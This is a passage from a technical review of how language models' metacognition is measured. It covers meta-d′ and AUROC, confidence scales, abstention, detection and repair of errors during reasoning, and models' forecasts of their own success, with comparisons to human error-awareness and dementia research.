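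If the task is harder, so that d′ is 1, the same rule gives high confidence to 45% of right answers and 22% of wrong ones, and the AUROC falls to about 0.66. The observer still uses its evidence perfectly, but has less of it. At a d′ of 0, every right answer is a lucky guess, and no observer could tell it from a wrong one. In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, Rahnev (2025) found the same dependence on difficulty in data from hundreds of people, whose AUROCs rose by about 2.3 standard deviations between the hardest and easiest versions of a task.

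Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the recorded confidence ratings. Suppose a model has a d′ of 2, but its finely graded ratings give an AUROC of only 0.66, which is what an ideal observer with a d′ of 1 would get. The model's meta-d′ is then about 1, and the ratio meta-d′/d′ is about 0.5. In practice, researchers fit meta-d′ to the whole pattern of ratings.

Fleming and Lau (2014) call this ratio metacognitive efficiency in *How to measure metacognition*. They interpret a value of 0.7 as a loss of 30% of the evidence between the decision and the confidence rating. The ratio can exceed 1 if the observer gets more information after answering, as a model might by checking its work before giving a rating. The ratio changed by only about 0.2 standard deviations between easy and hard tasks in Rahnev's comparison.

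### What the ratio requires

The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ only makes sense if the first-order task has two possible answers, and most reasoning problems have more. A model working out how many pens are left can write any number, so there is no hit rate or false-alarm rate. Some researchers instead treat "right" and "wrong" as the two kinds of stimulus. Cacioli objects that d′ and meta-d′ then both come from the same table of confidence against correctness, which keeps their ratio near 1 whatever the model does. Servajean and Servajean are less strict but also warn that the assumptions may fail. Researchers can also change the task, as in a method Liu and colleagues describe that converts multiple-choice questions into two-option questions, though recognizing the better of two answers is a different skill from calculating it.

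The standard method also assumes that the evidence is equally variable for both kinds of stimulus and that all items are about equally difficult. Test sets for language models usually break the second assumption because they mix easy and hard problems. A model can then separate its right answers from its wrong ones by assigning lower confidence to problems that look hard, without detecting an error in any particular solution. This problem affects AUROC as much as meta-d′.

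Reliability also depends on the number of trials. When Rahnev calculated people's scores separately from odd and even trials, the two sets correlated at 0.86 on average with 100 trials but only 0.42 with 50. Even with 400 trials, the reliability of people's ratios from one day to another was only 0.42, so a single measurement may be a poor measure of a lasting trait.

### Three models on two-choice tasks

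Servajean and Servajean applied the method to three tasks that suit it. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 classified 20,000 sentences as positive or negative, 10,000 as spoken or written, and 10,000 as intact or missing a "the". The models rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

| Task | Model | d′ | Meta-d′ | Ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
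| | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| | Mistral | 3.27 | 2.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Spoken or written | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| | Mistral | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

GPT-5's AUROC ranges from 0.73 to 0.87 across tasks, but its ratio stays between 0.83 and 0.87, so most of the variation in AUROC probably comes from the difficulty of the tasks rather than from how well GPT-5 recognizes its own errors. The two measures can also rank results differently. DeepSeek on the first task has a higher AUROC than Mistral on the second (0.80 against 0.67) but a lower ratio (0.69 against 0.77).

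The AUROCs are also lower than the theory predicts for finely graded ratings. An ideal observer with GPT-5's meta-d′ of 2.00 on the second task would have an AUROC of about 0.80, whereas GPT-5's was 0.73. On a five-point scale, many right and wrong answers get the same rating, and these ties move AUROC towards 0.5.

All nine ratios are below 1, so every model lost some of the available information, but GPT-5 lost only about 15%. This is good evidence of sensitivity in simple judgments about sentences. It is much weaker evidence of sensitivity in long chains of reasoning, where an early error can make every later step wrong.

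### The rating scale changes the result

Models rarely use most of a scale from 0 to 100 and tend to answer 90, 95 or 100. Dai and Wang tested whether other scales work better, using general knowledge questions, school mathematics problems and questions that invite common misconceptions. On the 0–100 scale, the six main models had AUROCs from 0.74 for Qwen3-30B to 0.88 for GPT-5.2. A scale from 0 to 20 gave the highest ratio for each of these models and for a seventh, smaller one. The improvement over the 0–100 scale was between 0.03 and 0.08. A scale from 0 to 5 was generally the worst of the five tested.

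The models did worse with unusual ranges. On a scale from 60 to 100, GPT-5.2's ratio fell from 0.92 to 0.69 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 0.74 to 0.58. On a scale from 3 to 38, 18% of Gemini's ratings were well outside the permitted range. Even replacing 100 with 97 as the top of the scale lowered every model's ratio slightly.

These ratios need some caution because Dai and Wang calculated both d′ and meta-d′ from confidence and correctness, the practice that Cacioli criticizes. They also had to divide the ratings into "high" and "low", with the cutoff 90% or 95% of the way up each scale. On the scale from 60 to 100, the 90% cutoff is 96, so if GPT-5.2 kept giving 95, its most common rating, that rating would move from "high" to "low". Some of the drop may come from this rule rather than from a loss of information. Calculating AUROC separately for each scale would avoid the problem because AUROC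 needs no cutoff. Until someone does so, it is safest not to compare models that used different scales.

### Declining to answer

Sensitivity is useful for selective abstention, in which a model withholds the answers it is least confident about. If Model B withheld every answer it rated below 90%, it would answer 70 questions and get them all right, whereas Model A could only answer all 100 or none.

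Cacioli measured this benefit in four small open models from Meta, Mistral and Google, which answered 8,000 factual questions at seven settings of randomness. Cacioli measured confidence as the average log-probability a model assigned to the tokens of its answer, not as a stated rating. Because the questions were open-ended, Cacioli replaced the meta-d′ ratio with an information measure, the fraction of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right that confidence removes. It is 0 when confidence is unrelated to correctness and would be 1 if confidence fully determined whether an answer was right.

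On the trivia questions, this fraction ranged from 0.15 for Gemma-2 to 0.30 for the base version of Llama-3. Cacioli then kept only the most confident half of each model's answers (50% coverage). Accuracy rose from 48% to 74% for base Llama-3 and from 58% to 83% for its instruction-trained version. Gemma-2 started as the most accurate model at 63% but reached only 80%, so with abstention it fell behind the instruction-trained Llama-3.

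The models with more informative confidence gained more from abstaining. The rank correlation between informativeness and gain was 0.80 in an earlier version of the paper and is 1.00 in the July 2026 version. With only four models, that difference amounts to one pair of neighbours swapping places, and a perfect match would occur by chance one time in 24. AUROC ranked the models in the same order, so it would have predicted the gains just as well.

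The grading correction matters more than the new figure it produced. The automatic grader had rejected many right answers because they were inside longer sentences, which understated the accuracy of the wordy Mistral model by 13 points. Mistral's confidence had seemed the most informative of the four models, but with better grading it ranked third. When a grader marks a right answer as wrong, a model's justified confidence in that answer lowers its measured sensitivity.

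Stronger models can gain from abstention too. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) introduced a method that estimates a model's confidence from outside the model. On a test of operating apps, dropping the 10% of attempts with the lowest estimates raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's accuracy from 80.5% to 89.2%. Dropping a tenth of the attempts could have raised accuracy by at most 8.9 points, so nearly all the dropped attempts must have been failures. The models' own stated confidence was less useful. In one comparison, 90% of the attempts with the highest stated confidence succeeded, compared with 98% of those with the highest estimates.

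A model's decision to abstain may also closely match its confidence without matching whether its answer is right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and either committed to it or replaced it with "I don't know". On average, the ratings predicted this choice better than they predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC 0.16 higher.

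Part of that gap could arise simply because models use their ratings to decide when to abstain. If a model withholds every answer it rates below 60, its ratings will predict its choices perfectly, however well or badly they track the truth. To test this, Kumaran took the four models that answered without a chain of thought and removed the part of their ratings that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median for predicting correctness was 0.49, about chance. Stated confidence therefore seems to include something like a readiness to stand by an answer, separate from evidence that the answer is right. The test depends on token probabilities capturing most of that evidence, which is less plausible for models that reason at length. Abstention was still somewhat useful, since every model withheld wrong answers more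 often than right ones in every test.

### What a rating after the answer leaves out

Suppose a model that usually gives 95% confidence makes the multiplication error in the pen problem, answers 259 and rates its confidence at 60%. The low rating will improve its AUROC. The model might have recognized that 17 × 4 is not 58, but it might equally give 60% to any problem with a two-digit multiplication. A researcher could test this by having the model solve the same problem many times and comparing its ratings for the right and wrong attempts, since general caution about multiplication would lower both equally.

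The rating also doesn't show when the doubt arose. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) found that the AUROC of Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratings in mathematics rose from 0.50 before the attempt to 0.79 after it, so the model evidently gained useful information between the two ratings. But it could have detected an error while writing the solution and carried on, or found the error only when the request for a rating prompted it to look back.

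Finally, these measures normally use only the final answer to determine correctness. If a model reaches 269 pens through two errors that cancel out, and reports low confidence because it detected one of them, its AUROC falls.

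## Noticing an error while making it

Researchers can record an instance of emergent awareness when a model writes an invalid step and then questions it, corrects it or lowers its stated confidence before anyone points to that step. An unprompted correction of step 3 in the pen problem is one example. Researchers may still ask for confidence ratings during the solution, as long as they ask after every step so that the request doesn't hint at which one is wrong.

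### The Error Awareness Task

Psychologists use the Error Awareness Task to test whether people notice an error as they make it. Colour words appear one at a time on a screen, mostly in a colour that doesn't match the word. The participant presses 1 for each word (a go trial) unless it repeats the word before it or its colour matches its meaning, such as "red" in red letters (no-go trials). Anyone who presses 1 on a no-go trial should press 2 on the next trial, whatever word it shows. The error counts as aware if the participant presses 2 and unaware if they press 1 again.

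Logan, Hill and Larson (2015), in *Cognitive control of conscious error awareness*, gave the task to 24 people with moderate or severe traumatic brain injuries and 37 healthy people. Each participant saw 900 words, including 183 no-go trials. The patients correctly withheld the press on 49% of the no-go trials and the healthy group on 52%. The patients reported 65% of their errors and the healthy group 71%, which was not a significant difference.

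That result is weak evidence that the patients' awareness was intact. With groups this small and variable, the data fit anything from a 6-point advantage for the patients to an 18-point advantage for the healthy group. The patients also scored close to the healthy group on tests of memory, language and attention. Patients whose injuries had caused longer periods of amnesia reported fewer of their errors (correlation −0.52). Recordings of brain activity showed a larger positive wave 200 to 400 milliseconds after errors that participants noticed than after ones they missed, and the wave was about the same size in both groups.

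The paper also reports that healthy people's awareness rose from 29% in the first half of the task to 76% in the second, while the patients' stayed at about 65%. These figures are hard to reconcile with the others. The two halves contained similar numbers of errors, so the healthy group's awareness over the whole task should be about 51%, not the reported 71%. The 29% is also lower than the rates for the two kinds of error it combines, 59% and 31%. Logan and colleagues warn that the change may reflect only sampling error and regression to the mean.

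The percentage of aware errors also doesn't account for how often a participant presses 2 after a correct response, so someone who pressed it at the slightest doubt would seem very aware of their errors.

### Hits, false alarms, delay and repair

The equivalent test for a language model needs four measures. The hit rate is the share of wrong steps that the model flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct steps that it flags. The delay is the number of steps between the error and the flag. The repair rate is the share of flagged errors that the model then corrects.

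Suppose a model makes the error in step 3 of the pen problem, finishes step 5, and then writes that 17 × 4 is 68. This is a hit with a delay of two steps, and if the model then reaches 269 pens, it has also repaired the error. If it had questioned the addition in step 4, that would strictly be a false alarm, because 340 + 58 is 398. A researcher might give partial credit for doubting a step that contains the wrong number, but should decide this before looking at the results.

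A model that flags every step has a hit rate of 100%, so the hit rate means little without the false-alarm rate. Even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms when most steps are correct. Suppose 50 of 1,000 steps are wrong, and a model flags 80% of the wrong steps and 5% of the correct ones. It flags 40 wrong steps and about 48 correct ones, so its precision, the share of flags that mark an error, is only 46%.

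A model that flags steps at random will eventually flag something after every error, so researchers should count only flags that come within a fixed number of steps and apply the same limit after correct steps. They should also compare the repair rates for flagged and unflagged errors, because a model can reach the right answer without detecting anything, for instance when a second error cancels the first. If the model recovers just as often from unflagged errors, its flags are not helping it recover.

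### Confidence at the first wrong step

Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, tested whether models' confidence falls when they make an error. Four small open models (7 to 15 billion parameters), trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length, wrote 15,200 solutions to mathematics problems. After each step, they rated their confidence that the step was correct and that everything so far was correct.

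Theron then kept only the problems that a model solved on some attempts and failed on others, since the model could at least sometimes avoid those errors. This left 3,873 solutions. Claude Opus 5.5, which saw the reference solution but not the confidence ratings, marked the first wrong step in each flawed solution. The analysis included 2,017 flawed solutions. In a blind check of 30 solutions, Theron agreed with Claude's choice of step on 28.

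The models' confidence at the first wrong step averaged between 95% and 99.9%. Theron also measured how often confidence in the solution so far fell by at least 10 points at the first wrong step (the hit rate) and at the same point in correct solutions to the same problem (the false-alarm rate).

| Model | Drop at a wrong step | Drop at a correct step | AUROC at equal step number |
|---|---|---|---|
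| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 1.4% | 0.537 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.7% | 4.1% | 0.561 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.525 |
| Phi-4 | 0% | 0% | 0.500 |

Only Llama's confidence fell often enough to show much discrimination, but the d′ calculated from its two rates was only about 0.4. Phi-4 made just 66 errors in the analysed solutions, so its results are less certain than the others.

The AUROC in the last column compares only steps with the same number, such as fourth steps with other fourth steps. Theron counted every step from the first error onwards as off track, so later steps were more likely to be off track, and the step number alone could give an AUROC of about 0.7. If steps with different numbers were compared, a model whose confidence fell as it wrote, regardless of errors, would appear to be detecting them.

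The models' ratings of the whole solution were also inconsistent with their ratings of the steps. Someone who is 95% sure of each of five steps, given that the earlier ones are right, should be only about 77% sure of all five. But the models mostly gave the same number for the step and the whole solution, and at the first wrong step the two ratings differed by less than half a point on average.

Theron's results are strong evidence against using these models' step-by-step ratings to find errors. The models may still detect errors in some other way, since a written percentage may poorly express what a model has computed. For instance, in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) could predict from hidden states whether a solution was right, even though the models' stated confidence barely differed between right and wrong solutions.

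### Inserting doubt from outside

Theron next tested whether the models could recover if someone else supplied the doubt. He cut solutions off just after the first wrong step, replaced both ratings with either 95% or 10%, and had the model continue. He did the same after correct steps. The low rating gives no information about what the error is or how to fix it.

| Model | Right answers after a wrong step (95% → 10%) | Right answers after a correct step (95% → 10%) | Break-even precision |
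|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% → 27.5% | 92.6% → 89.1% | 35.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% → 20.8% | 81.8% → 68.8% | 56.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7% → 8.4% | 69.7% → 62.1% | 67.3% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% → 24.5% | 93.8% → 75.7% | 44.6% |

Inserting doubt after a wrong step raised the share of right answers by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points, but inserting it after a correct step lowered the share by 3.5 to 18.1 points. In another version, the models were prompted to re-examine earlier steps whenever their confidence in the solution was below 50%. This helped all four models recover from more errors, but it also increased Llama's drop in accuracy after correct steps to 22.8 points.

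The last column shows how precise an outside monitor would have to be for inserted doubt to do more good than harm. If a share *p* of the monitor's flags mark real errors, the average change in accuracy per flag is:

change = *p* × gain − (1 − *p*) × loss

The net gain is zero when the precision *p* equals the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. Llama gained 10.2 points after wrong steps and lost 13.0 after correct ones, so it needs a precision of 13.0 / 23.2, or 56%, to break even. With the instruction to re-examine earlier steps, the thresholds ranged from 20.5% for Phi-4 to 81.4% for Mistral. Phi-4's low threshold is based on only 25 problems and a loss that was not statistically significant.

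A monitor that catches 80% of wrong steps and falsely flags 5% of correct ones has a precision of 46% when one step in 20 is wrong. At that precision, inserting doubt would help Qwen and just barely help Phi-4, but it would make Llama and Mistral less accurate. False alarms also accumulate over a long solution. At a 5% rate, about 23% of solutions would have at least one false alarm in their first five correct steps.

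The thresholds in the table may also be too low. They compare a 10% rating with an inserted 95% rating, whereas a real monitor would usually replace whatever rating the model wrote. Mistral recovered from 6.6% of its errors when Theron left the model's own ratings in place, so inserting the 10% rating raised recovery by only 1.8 percentage points over that baseline.

### Detection and repair

Theron concludes that the main obstacle to self-correction in these models is detecting errors rather than fixing them. He cites a 2024 finding by Tyen and colleagues that language models could not locate errors in reasoning but could correct them when told where they were. Theron's experiment extends this finding to solutions in progress and to a signal that contains no diagnosis of the error.

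The models were also poor at repairing errors. Even when Theron added a one-sentence warning that the step probably contained an error, they reached the right answer in only 13% to 43% of attempts. Each model could sometimes solve the problems on which it made these errors, so a lack of ability cannot fully explain the low success rate.

The models also reconsidered correct steps almost as often as wrong ones. With an instruction to re-examine low-confidence work and an inserted confidence rating of 10%, Llama used words such as "wait" or "mistake" in 92% of continuations after both wrong and correct steps. Qwen did so in 47% of continuations after wrong steps and 42% after correct ones. The models were responding to the inserted rating, and their reconsideration did little to distinguish wrong steps from correct ones.

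Qwen sometimes recovered from an error without any visible sign of noticing it. When it continued from a wrong step with its own ratings, it reached the right answer 21% of the time, but only 1.4% of its continuations contained wording that indicated it had noticed an error. Checking a model's final answer therefore measures whether it recovered, not whether it noticed the error.

### Models trained to reason at length

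Developers now train many models, called reasoning models, to write a long chain of thought before answering. The training usually rewards correct final answers, and these models often revisit earlier steps. The training could improve error detection, repair or both, but it could also just make the first attempt better.

In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), reasoning models recovered from errors more often than ordinary models on some tasks and less often on others. The paper compared solutions in which its analysis had detected at least one failure. On tasks where step-by-step computation helps, the reasoning models still reached the right answer two to three times as often as the ordinary ones. On LogiQA2, a logic test, the ordinary models recovered more often. On two tests of reasoning about images, the reasoning models did better mainly because they made fewer logical errors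 in the first place.

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, studied what happens when a reasoning model keeps checking an answer it has already reached. They collected 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight models, the largest with 685 billion parameters. More than 90% of the checks left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Checking took up 17% to 48% of the text but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

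The 2% figure understates the checks' value, because a model cannot correct an answer that is already right. If checking raises a model's accuracy from 80% to 83%, checking has fixed at least 15% of the wrong answers, even if very few checks changed anything. Kang and colleagues' method also misses errors that a model catches before it reaches its first answer. Still, *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found an even smaller benefit for DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model from early 2025. The model's checks after answering fixed only five failed answers, all by changing the formatting.

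Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, tested error detection by inserting simple mistakes, such as 3 + 4 = 6, into the chains of thought of four reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They compared the conclusion of each chain of thought with the final answer. On primary-school word problems, the three DeepSeek models corrected the mistake in the chain of thought less than 6% of the time. But in 55% to 78% of cases, they gave the right final answer after a chain of thought that ended with the wrong one. Qwen3-4B corrected the mistake in its chain of thought in 43% of the word problems and 82% of a set of harder problems.

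The models might have remembered the answers from training, or ignored the chain of thought and solved the problem again. To test these explanations, Phan and colleagues tried new problems, hid the question so that only the flawed reasoning remained, and made the final answer begin with a phrase referring to that reasoning. In each case, the models still silently corrected errors. The researchers call this a hidden critique ability.

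The models were much worse at recovering from their own errors. When Phan and colleagues inserted no mistakes, at most 1.9% of all solutions had a wrong chain of thought followed by a right answer. Most chains of thought were right, so the recovery rate among wrong ones is more useful. That rate was between 0% and 11%, depending on the model and the problems, still far below the rate for inserted mistakes.

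A likely reason is that the inserted mistakes were too easy. A capable model would seldom write 3 + 4 = 6, so it can reject that line when it appears in its context. When a model makes its own error, the weakness that caused the error may also prevent the model from detecting it. The model might also detect that the text was inserted, although *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) found that models were only modestly able to detect edits, even when warned. In either case, tests with inserted mistakes probably overstate how well models catch their own errors.

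Phan and colleagues also found a pattern in the hidden states that distinguished silent corrections from ordinary answers. Strengthening this pattern raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on problems with inserted mistakes from 77% to nearly 90%, and weakening it lowered accuracy to just over 50%. When the models checked supplied solutions for errors, strengthening the pattern raised their hit rates by about 5 points on one test. In a few cases it also made them reject more correct solutions, but the net effect was still positive. Improvements on ordinary problems were mostly small.

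### Writing "wait" and detecting an error

Reasoning models often write "wait" before they reconsider a step, but the word may not mean that they have detected an error. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word through the training of open models with up to 32 billion parameters and found that models mostly pick it up from training data. In 17 of 18 cases where a model didn't use the word before reinforcement learning (training by reward), it still hardly used it afterwards, even though the training greatly improved its mathematics.

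A model can stop using the word "wait" as it improves. Kou and colleagues taught a small model to begin sentences with "Wait" and then trained it with rewards. Its accuracy rose from 41% to 78%, and it stopped using the word entirely. The absence of "wait" is therefore poor evidence that a model isn't checking its work.

To find out what "wait" indicates when a model writes it, researchers gave models the beginnings of solutions in two versions, one correct and one with an arithmetic error, and recorded whether the word appeared within the next two sentences. Before reinforcement learning, OLMo-3, a model with 7 billion parameters, wrote it after 47.1% of the errors and 19.9% of the correct versions. After this training, the figures were 73.7% and 25.4%, and d′, which measures how well the word distinguishes errors from correct versions, had risen from 0.77 to 1.29.

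OLMo-3 therefore became better at separating errors from correct work, and also more inclined to write "wait" in general. But if one step in 20 is wrong, only about 13% of its "waits" would follow an error at those final rates. The result may not apply to other ways of training. In versions of OLMo-3 that had first learned from worked examples, reinforcement learning changed d′ only slightly, from 0.82 to 1.02 in the smaller model and from 0.97 to 0.86 in the larger one.

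Heavy backtracking can also be a sign that a solution is going badly. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) examined solutions to difficult competition problems and found heavy backtracking in about 98% of the wrong ones and about 80% of the right ones. It typically began earlier in the right solutions. On one set of problems, it began after about 2,500 words in right solutions and about 3,500 in wrong ones. Hard problems probably cause both more errors and more backtracking, so the higher rate in wrong solutions doesn't mean that backtracking is harmful.

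d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes of strategy in more than a million chains of thought. Such changes were rare, did not become more frequent with training and seldom improved accuracy. Accuracy did improve when the researchers triggered a change at points where the model was very uncertain about what to write next. Like Theron's inserted doubt, this suggests that models can benefit from reconsidering but often fail to do so at the right moment.

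### Errors in tool use and a newer model

A model working as an agent acts through software tools, for example to change a customer's phone plan. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, made tools fail during such tasks and recorded whether the agent treated the result as a problem. Agents did so in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an error message, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also did so in 26.8% of trials in which the tool had worked properly. The 58.8% figure is more relevant to reasoning failures, because a wrong step in a chain of thought also comes without an error message.

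Kraishan tested three pairs of models, each with a reasoning version and an ordinary version from the same family. The failures were faults in the tools rather than the agents' own errors. The reasoning versions noticed failures 9.3 points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often, and they recovered about equally often. An instruction to check every result did not clearly change detection in the one pair that received it. Three pairs are too few to show that reasoning models in general notice less.

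In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) used errors that agents had made themselves. In one case, an agent had enabled roaming on the wrong phone line and received a message that the action had succeeded. They restored the situation just after each error and had 12 models continue from there. The models received either no help, a notice that an earlier action was wrong, the location of that action, or a plan for repairing the error.

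OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, the most capable model in the main comparison, corrected 21% of the errors with no help, 21% with the notice, 27% with the location and 43% with the plan. Only about half of the errors it faced had a known fix, so these percentages understate how well it did. No other model corrected more than 3% without help or 5% with the notice or the location. With the plan, the next best model corrected 19%.

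Knowing the error's location made little difference for most of these models, which seems to conflict with Theron's emphasis on detection. The kind of repair may explain this, since a model can fix an arithmetic error by recalculating, but an agent may have to work out which actions will undo a change without damaging anything else. Most of the models were also continuing from another model's work, so the experiment is weaker evidence of how well they notice their own errors.

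On the tasks with a simulated customer, GPT-6.1-sol told the customer about the error in 74% of its runs without a repair plan, while no other model did so in more than 6%. Those runs seem to include some in which the researchers had already told the model about the error, so 74% is not the rate at which it noticed errors on its own. Every run began with an error, so a false-alarm rate could not be measured.

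## Forecasting failure and learning from it

Asking a model to forecast its own success is one test of its anticipatory awareness. Its forecasts may not distinguish the tasks it will fail from those it will complete, and they may stay the same no matter how often it fails. A theory that psychologists developed for dementia helps find the cause of the second problem.

### The Cognitive Awareness Model

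Agnew and Morris proposed the Cognitive Awareness Model in 1998 to explain why people with Alzheimer's disease are often unaware of their memory loss. As Sigala and colleagues describe it, awareness depends on four things: a store of knowledge about one's own abilities, information about current performance, a comparator that detects any mismatch between the two, and a process that then updates the store.

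Suppose a woman who believes her memory is excellent recalls only three words from a list of twelve. If her comparator is damaged, she will not notice that three is far fewer than she expected, a condition clinicians call executive anosognosia. In mnemonic anosognosia, the comparator works but updating fails, so the result may dismay her, yet the next morning she will still say her memory is excellent. An interviewer who met her only the next morning could not tell which condition she had.

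Mograbi, Brown and Morris introduced the term "petrified self" in 2009 for a self-image that is stable but out of date because recent experience no longer updates it. *The Petrified Self 10 Years After* (Lenzoni, Morris and Mograbi, 2020) stresses that the metaphor is about what people say about themselves and does not mean that people with dementia cannot change.

Researchers disagree about the cause. In one study that Lenzoni and colleagues cite, patients with Alzheimer's disease estimated their memory more accurately after a test, but an hour later their estimates were as inaccurate as before it. Their comparators evidently worked well enough to shift the estimates temporarily. Other evidence points to a faulty comparator. Brain imaging has often linked unawareness to frontal regions involved in monitoring, and some patients judge their individual answers poorly even when their estimate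 for the whole test is reasonable.

Lenzoni and colleagues consider failed updating the main cause in Alzheimer's disease, while *Awareness of Cognitive Decline in Patients With Alzheimer's Disease*, a systematic review, names both causes. Sigala and colleagues treat the question as open, especially for brain injuries. The one-hour result seems the most direct evidence because the researchers followed the same people's estimates through each stage, whereas imaging only shows which damage tends to accompany unawareness.

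A language model's self-knowledge is whatever its weights and context lead it to state about its abilities. It can compare these statements with its own work and with any test results, error messages or verdicts from a user. Within a conversation, it can detect a mismatch and revise its next forecast, but its weights stay the same. Once the conversation ends, even a model that detects every mismatch resembles a patient who can notice errors but can't update their self-knowledge.

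### Forecasts about oneself and forecasts about difficulty

A model's forecast of its own performance can be useful without drawing on any self-knowledge. Someone who has never used the model can predict that it will do better on 7 × 8 than on an olympiad problem. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested whether models' forecasts reflect anything beyond this general sense of which problems are hard.

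In one study, 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, received six sets of 421 to 1,000 questions. The sets covered general knowledge, academic subjects, legal contracts, scientific programming and two levels of competition mathematics. Before attempting a question, each model said yes or no when asked whether it could answer correctly without some form of help, such as the multiple-choice options or a worked solution. On the factual and legal questions, the models largely agreed about which ones were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes.

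The main test compared models in pairs. Suppose Claude predicts that it can answer a question and Gemini predicts that it cannot. If their forecasts reflect their individual abilities, Claude should tend to do better on that question, and Gemini should tend to do better on questions where the forecasts are reversed. But if both forecasts depend only on how hard the question seems, and Gemini is more cautious, their disagreement indicates only that the question is moderately difficult and doesn't help predict which model will answer it correctly.

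For each pair of models, Moran and Whiting correlated the difference between the two models' forecasts with the difference between their results. The average correlation was 0.037 for general knowledge, 0.025 for olympiad mathematics and 0.072 for the easier competition mathematics, where 1 is a perfect match. They then shuffled the questions separately for each model, keeping each forecast with its result. This preserves how well each model forecasts its own results but removes agreement about which questions are hard. The correlations were clearly higher in the shuffled data than in the real data, except on the easier mathematics. One model's forecasts therefore predicted another model's results almost as well as they predicted the first model's own results.

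Even the small correlations that remained could have come from differences in overall accuracy. If a good model is compared with one that fails every question and always forecasts failure, any variation in the difference between them comes from the good model. Its ordinary ability to tell which questions are hard will then look like knowledge of its advantage over the other model. When Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy, the correlation disappeared on everything except the easier mathematics.

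That exception came almost entirely from pairs of one reasoning model and one ordinary model, where the median correlation was 0.129. Many of the reasoning models had simply solved the problem when asked for a forecast. Someone who works out 17 × 24 before saying whether they can do it is reporting on an attempt, which requires no anticipatory awareness. Pairs of two reasoning models showed no significant correlation, which Moran and Whiting take as further evidence that these models were computing rather than introspecting. This is weaker evidence of the confound than the worked solutions in the models' responses, because two models that had both tried a problem could still differ in confidence if one attempt had gone badly.

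In another test, Moran and Whiting chose one representative model for each set, or two for general knowledge, and asked it for each forecast 20 times. In six of the seven comparisons, the average forecast of all the models predicted the representative's results better than the representative's own forecasts did. In the other, they did about equally well. For GPT-4o on the easier mathematics, the AUROC was 0.74 for the group's forecasts and 0.63 for its own. However, averaging over different models removes errors that remain when one model repeats its forecast, so the group could predict better even if each model had some private knowledge. A stricter test would check whether adding a model's own forecast to the group's improves the prediction.

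The yes-or-no format also limits the conclusion because it discards differences in confidence. If Claude is 95% sure of an answer and Gemini is 60% sure, both say yes. Converting a normally distributed signal to yes or no lowers its correlation with another variable by about 20% if half the answers are yes, and by about 40% if nine in ten are. The format could therefore hide a weak effect of self-knowledge, but it would only shrink a strong one. It also can't explain the gap between the real and shuffled data, because both contain the same yes-or-no answers.

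The study is good evidence that these forecasts mostly reflect how hard the questions are for models in general. It is weaker evidence that the models have no individual self-knowledge, since asking them for percentages or for choices with consequences might reveal more. A simple classifier beat the model's own forecasts on three of the six sets, using features of the question and of the model's explanation, such as its length and hedging words. The classifier had learned from examples marked right or wrong, which the models had not, but the result suggests that a yes-or-no forecast leaves out useful information.

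### Testing choices instead of statements

Animals cannot report their confidence, so psychologists let them decline difficult trials and observe which ones they decline. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) adapted this method for 17 language models. In the Delegate Game (Ackerman, 2026), a model first sees how a teammate did on 50 questions. It then chooses whether to answer each new question itself or delegate it to the teammate, aiming to get as many right as possible as a team. A separate test shows which questions the model can answer on its own.

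A model could do well at this game by delegating whatever looks hard. Ackerman therefore controlled for features such as topic, length and human ratings of difficulty, and for some models, their own guesses about how many college-educated people would know the answer. The models' choices still correlated with whether they had answered correctly before, but never above about 0.3, and few models showed the effect on all four sets of questions. For models that provided token probabilities, Ackerman also compared their choices with how evenly they had spread probability over the possible answers, a measure of uncertainty, and the highest correlation was nearly 0.5. Models could also succeed in a version where they wrote only their choice, so written reasoning cannot explain the whole effect.

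The practical benefit was small. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better with its teammate than the stronger of the two would have done alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two sets of questions. A model may also use its uncertainty but set the wrong threshold for delegating. *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, an interim report on the same work, found that Grok 3 delegated too often and GPT-4.1 too rarely.

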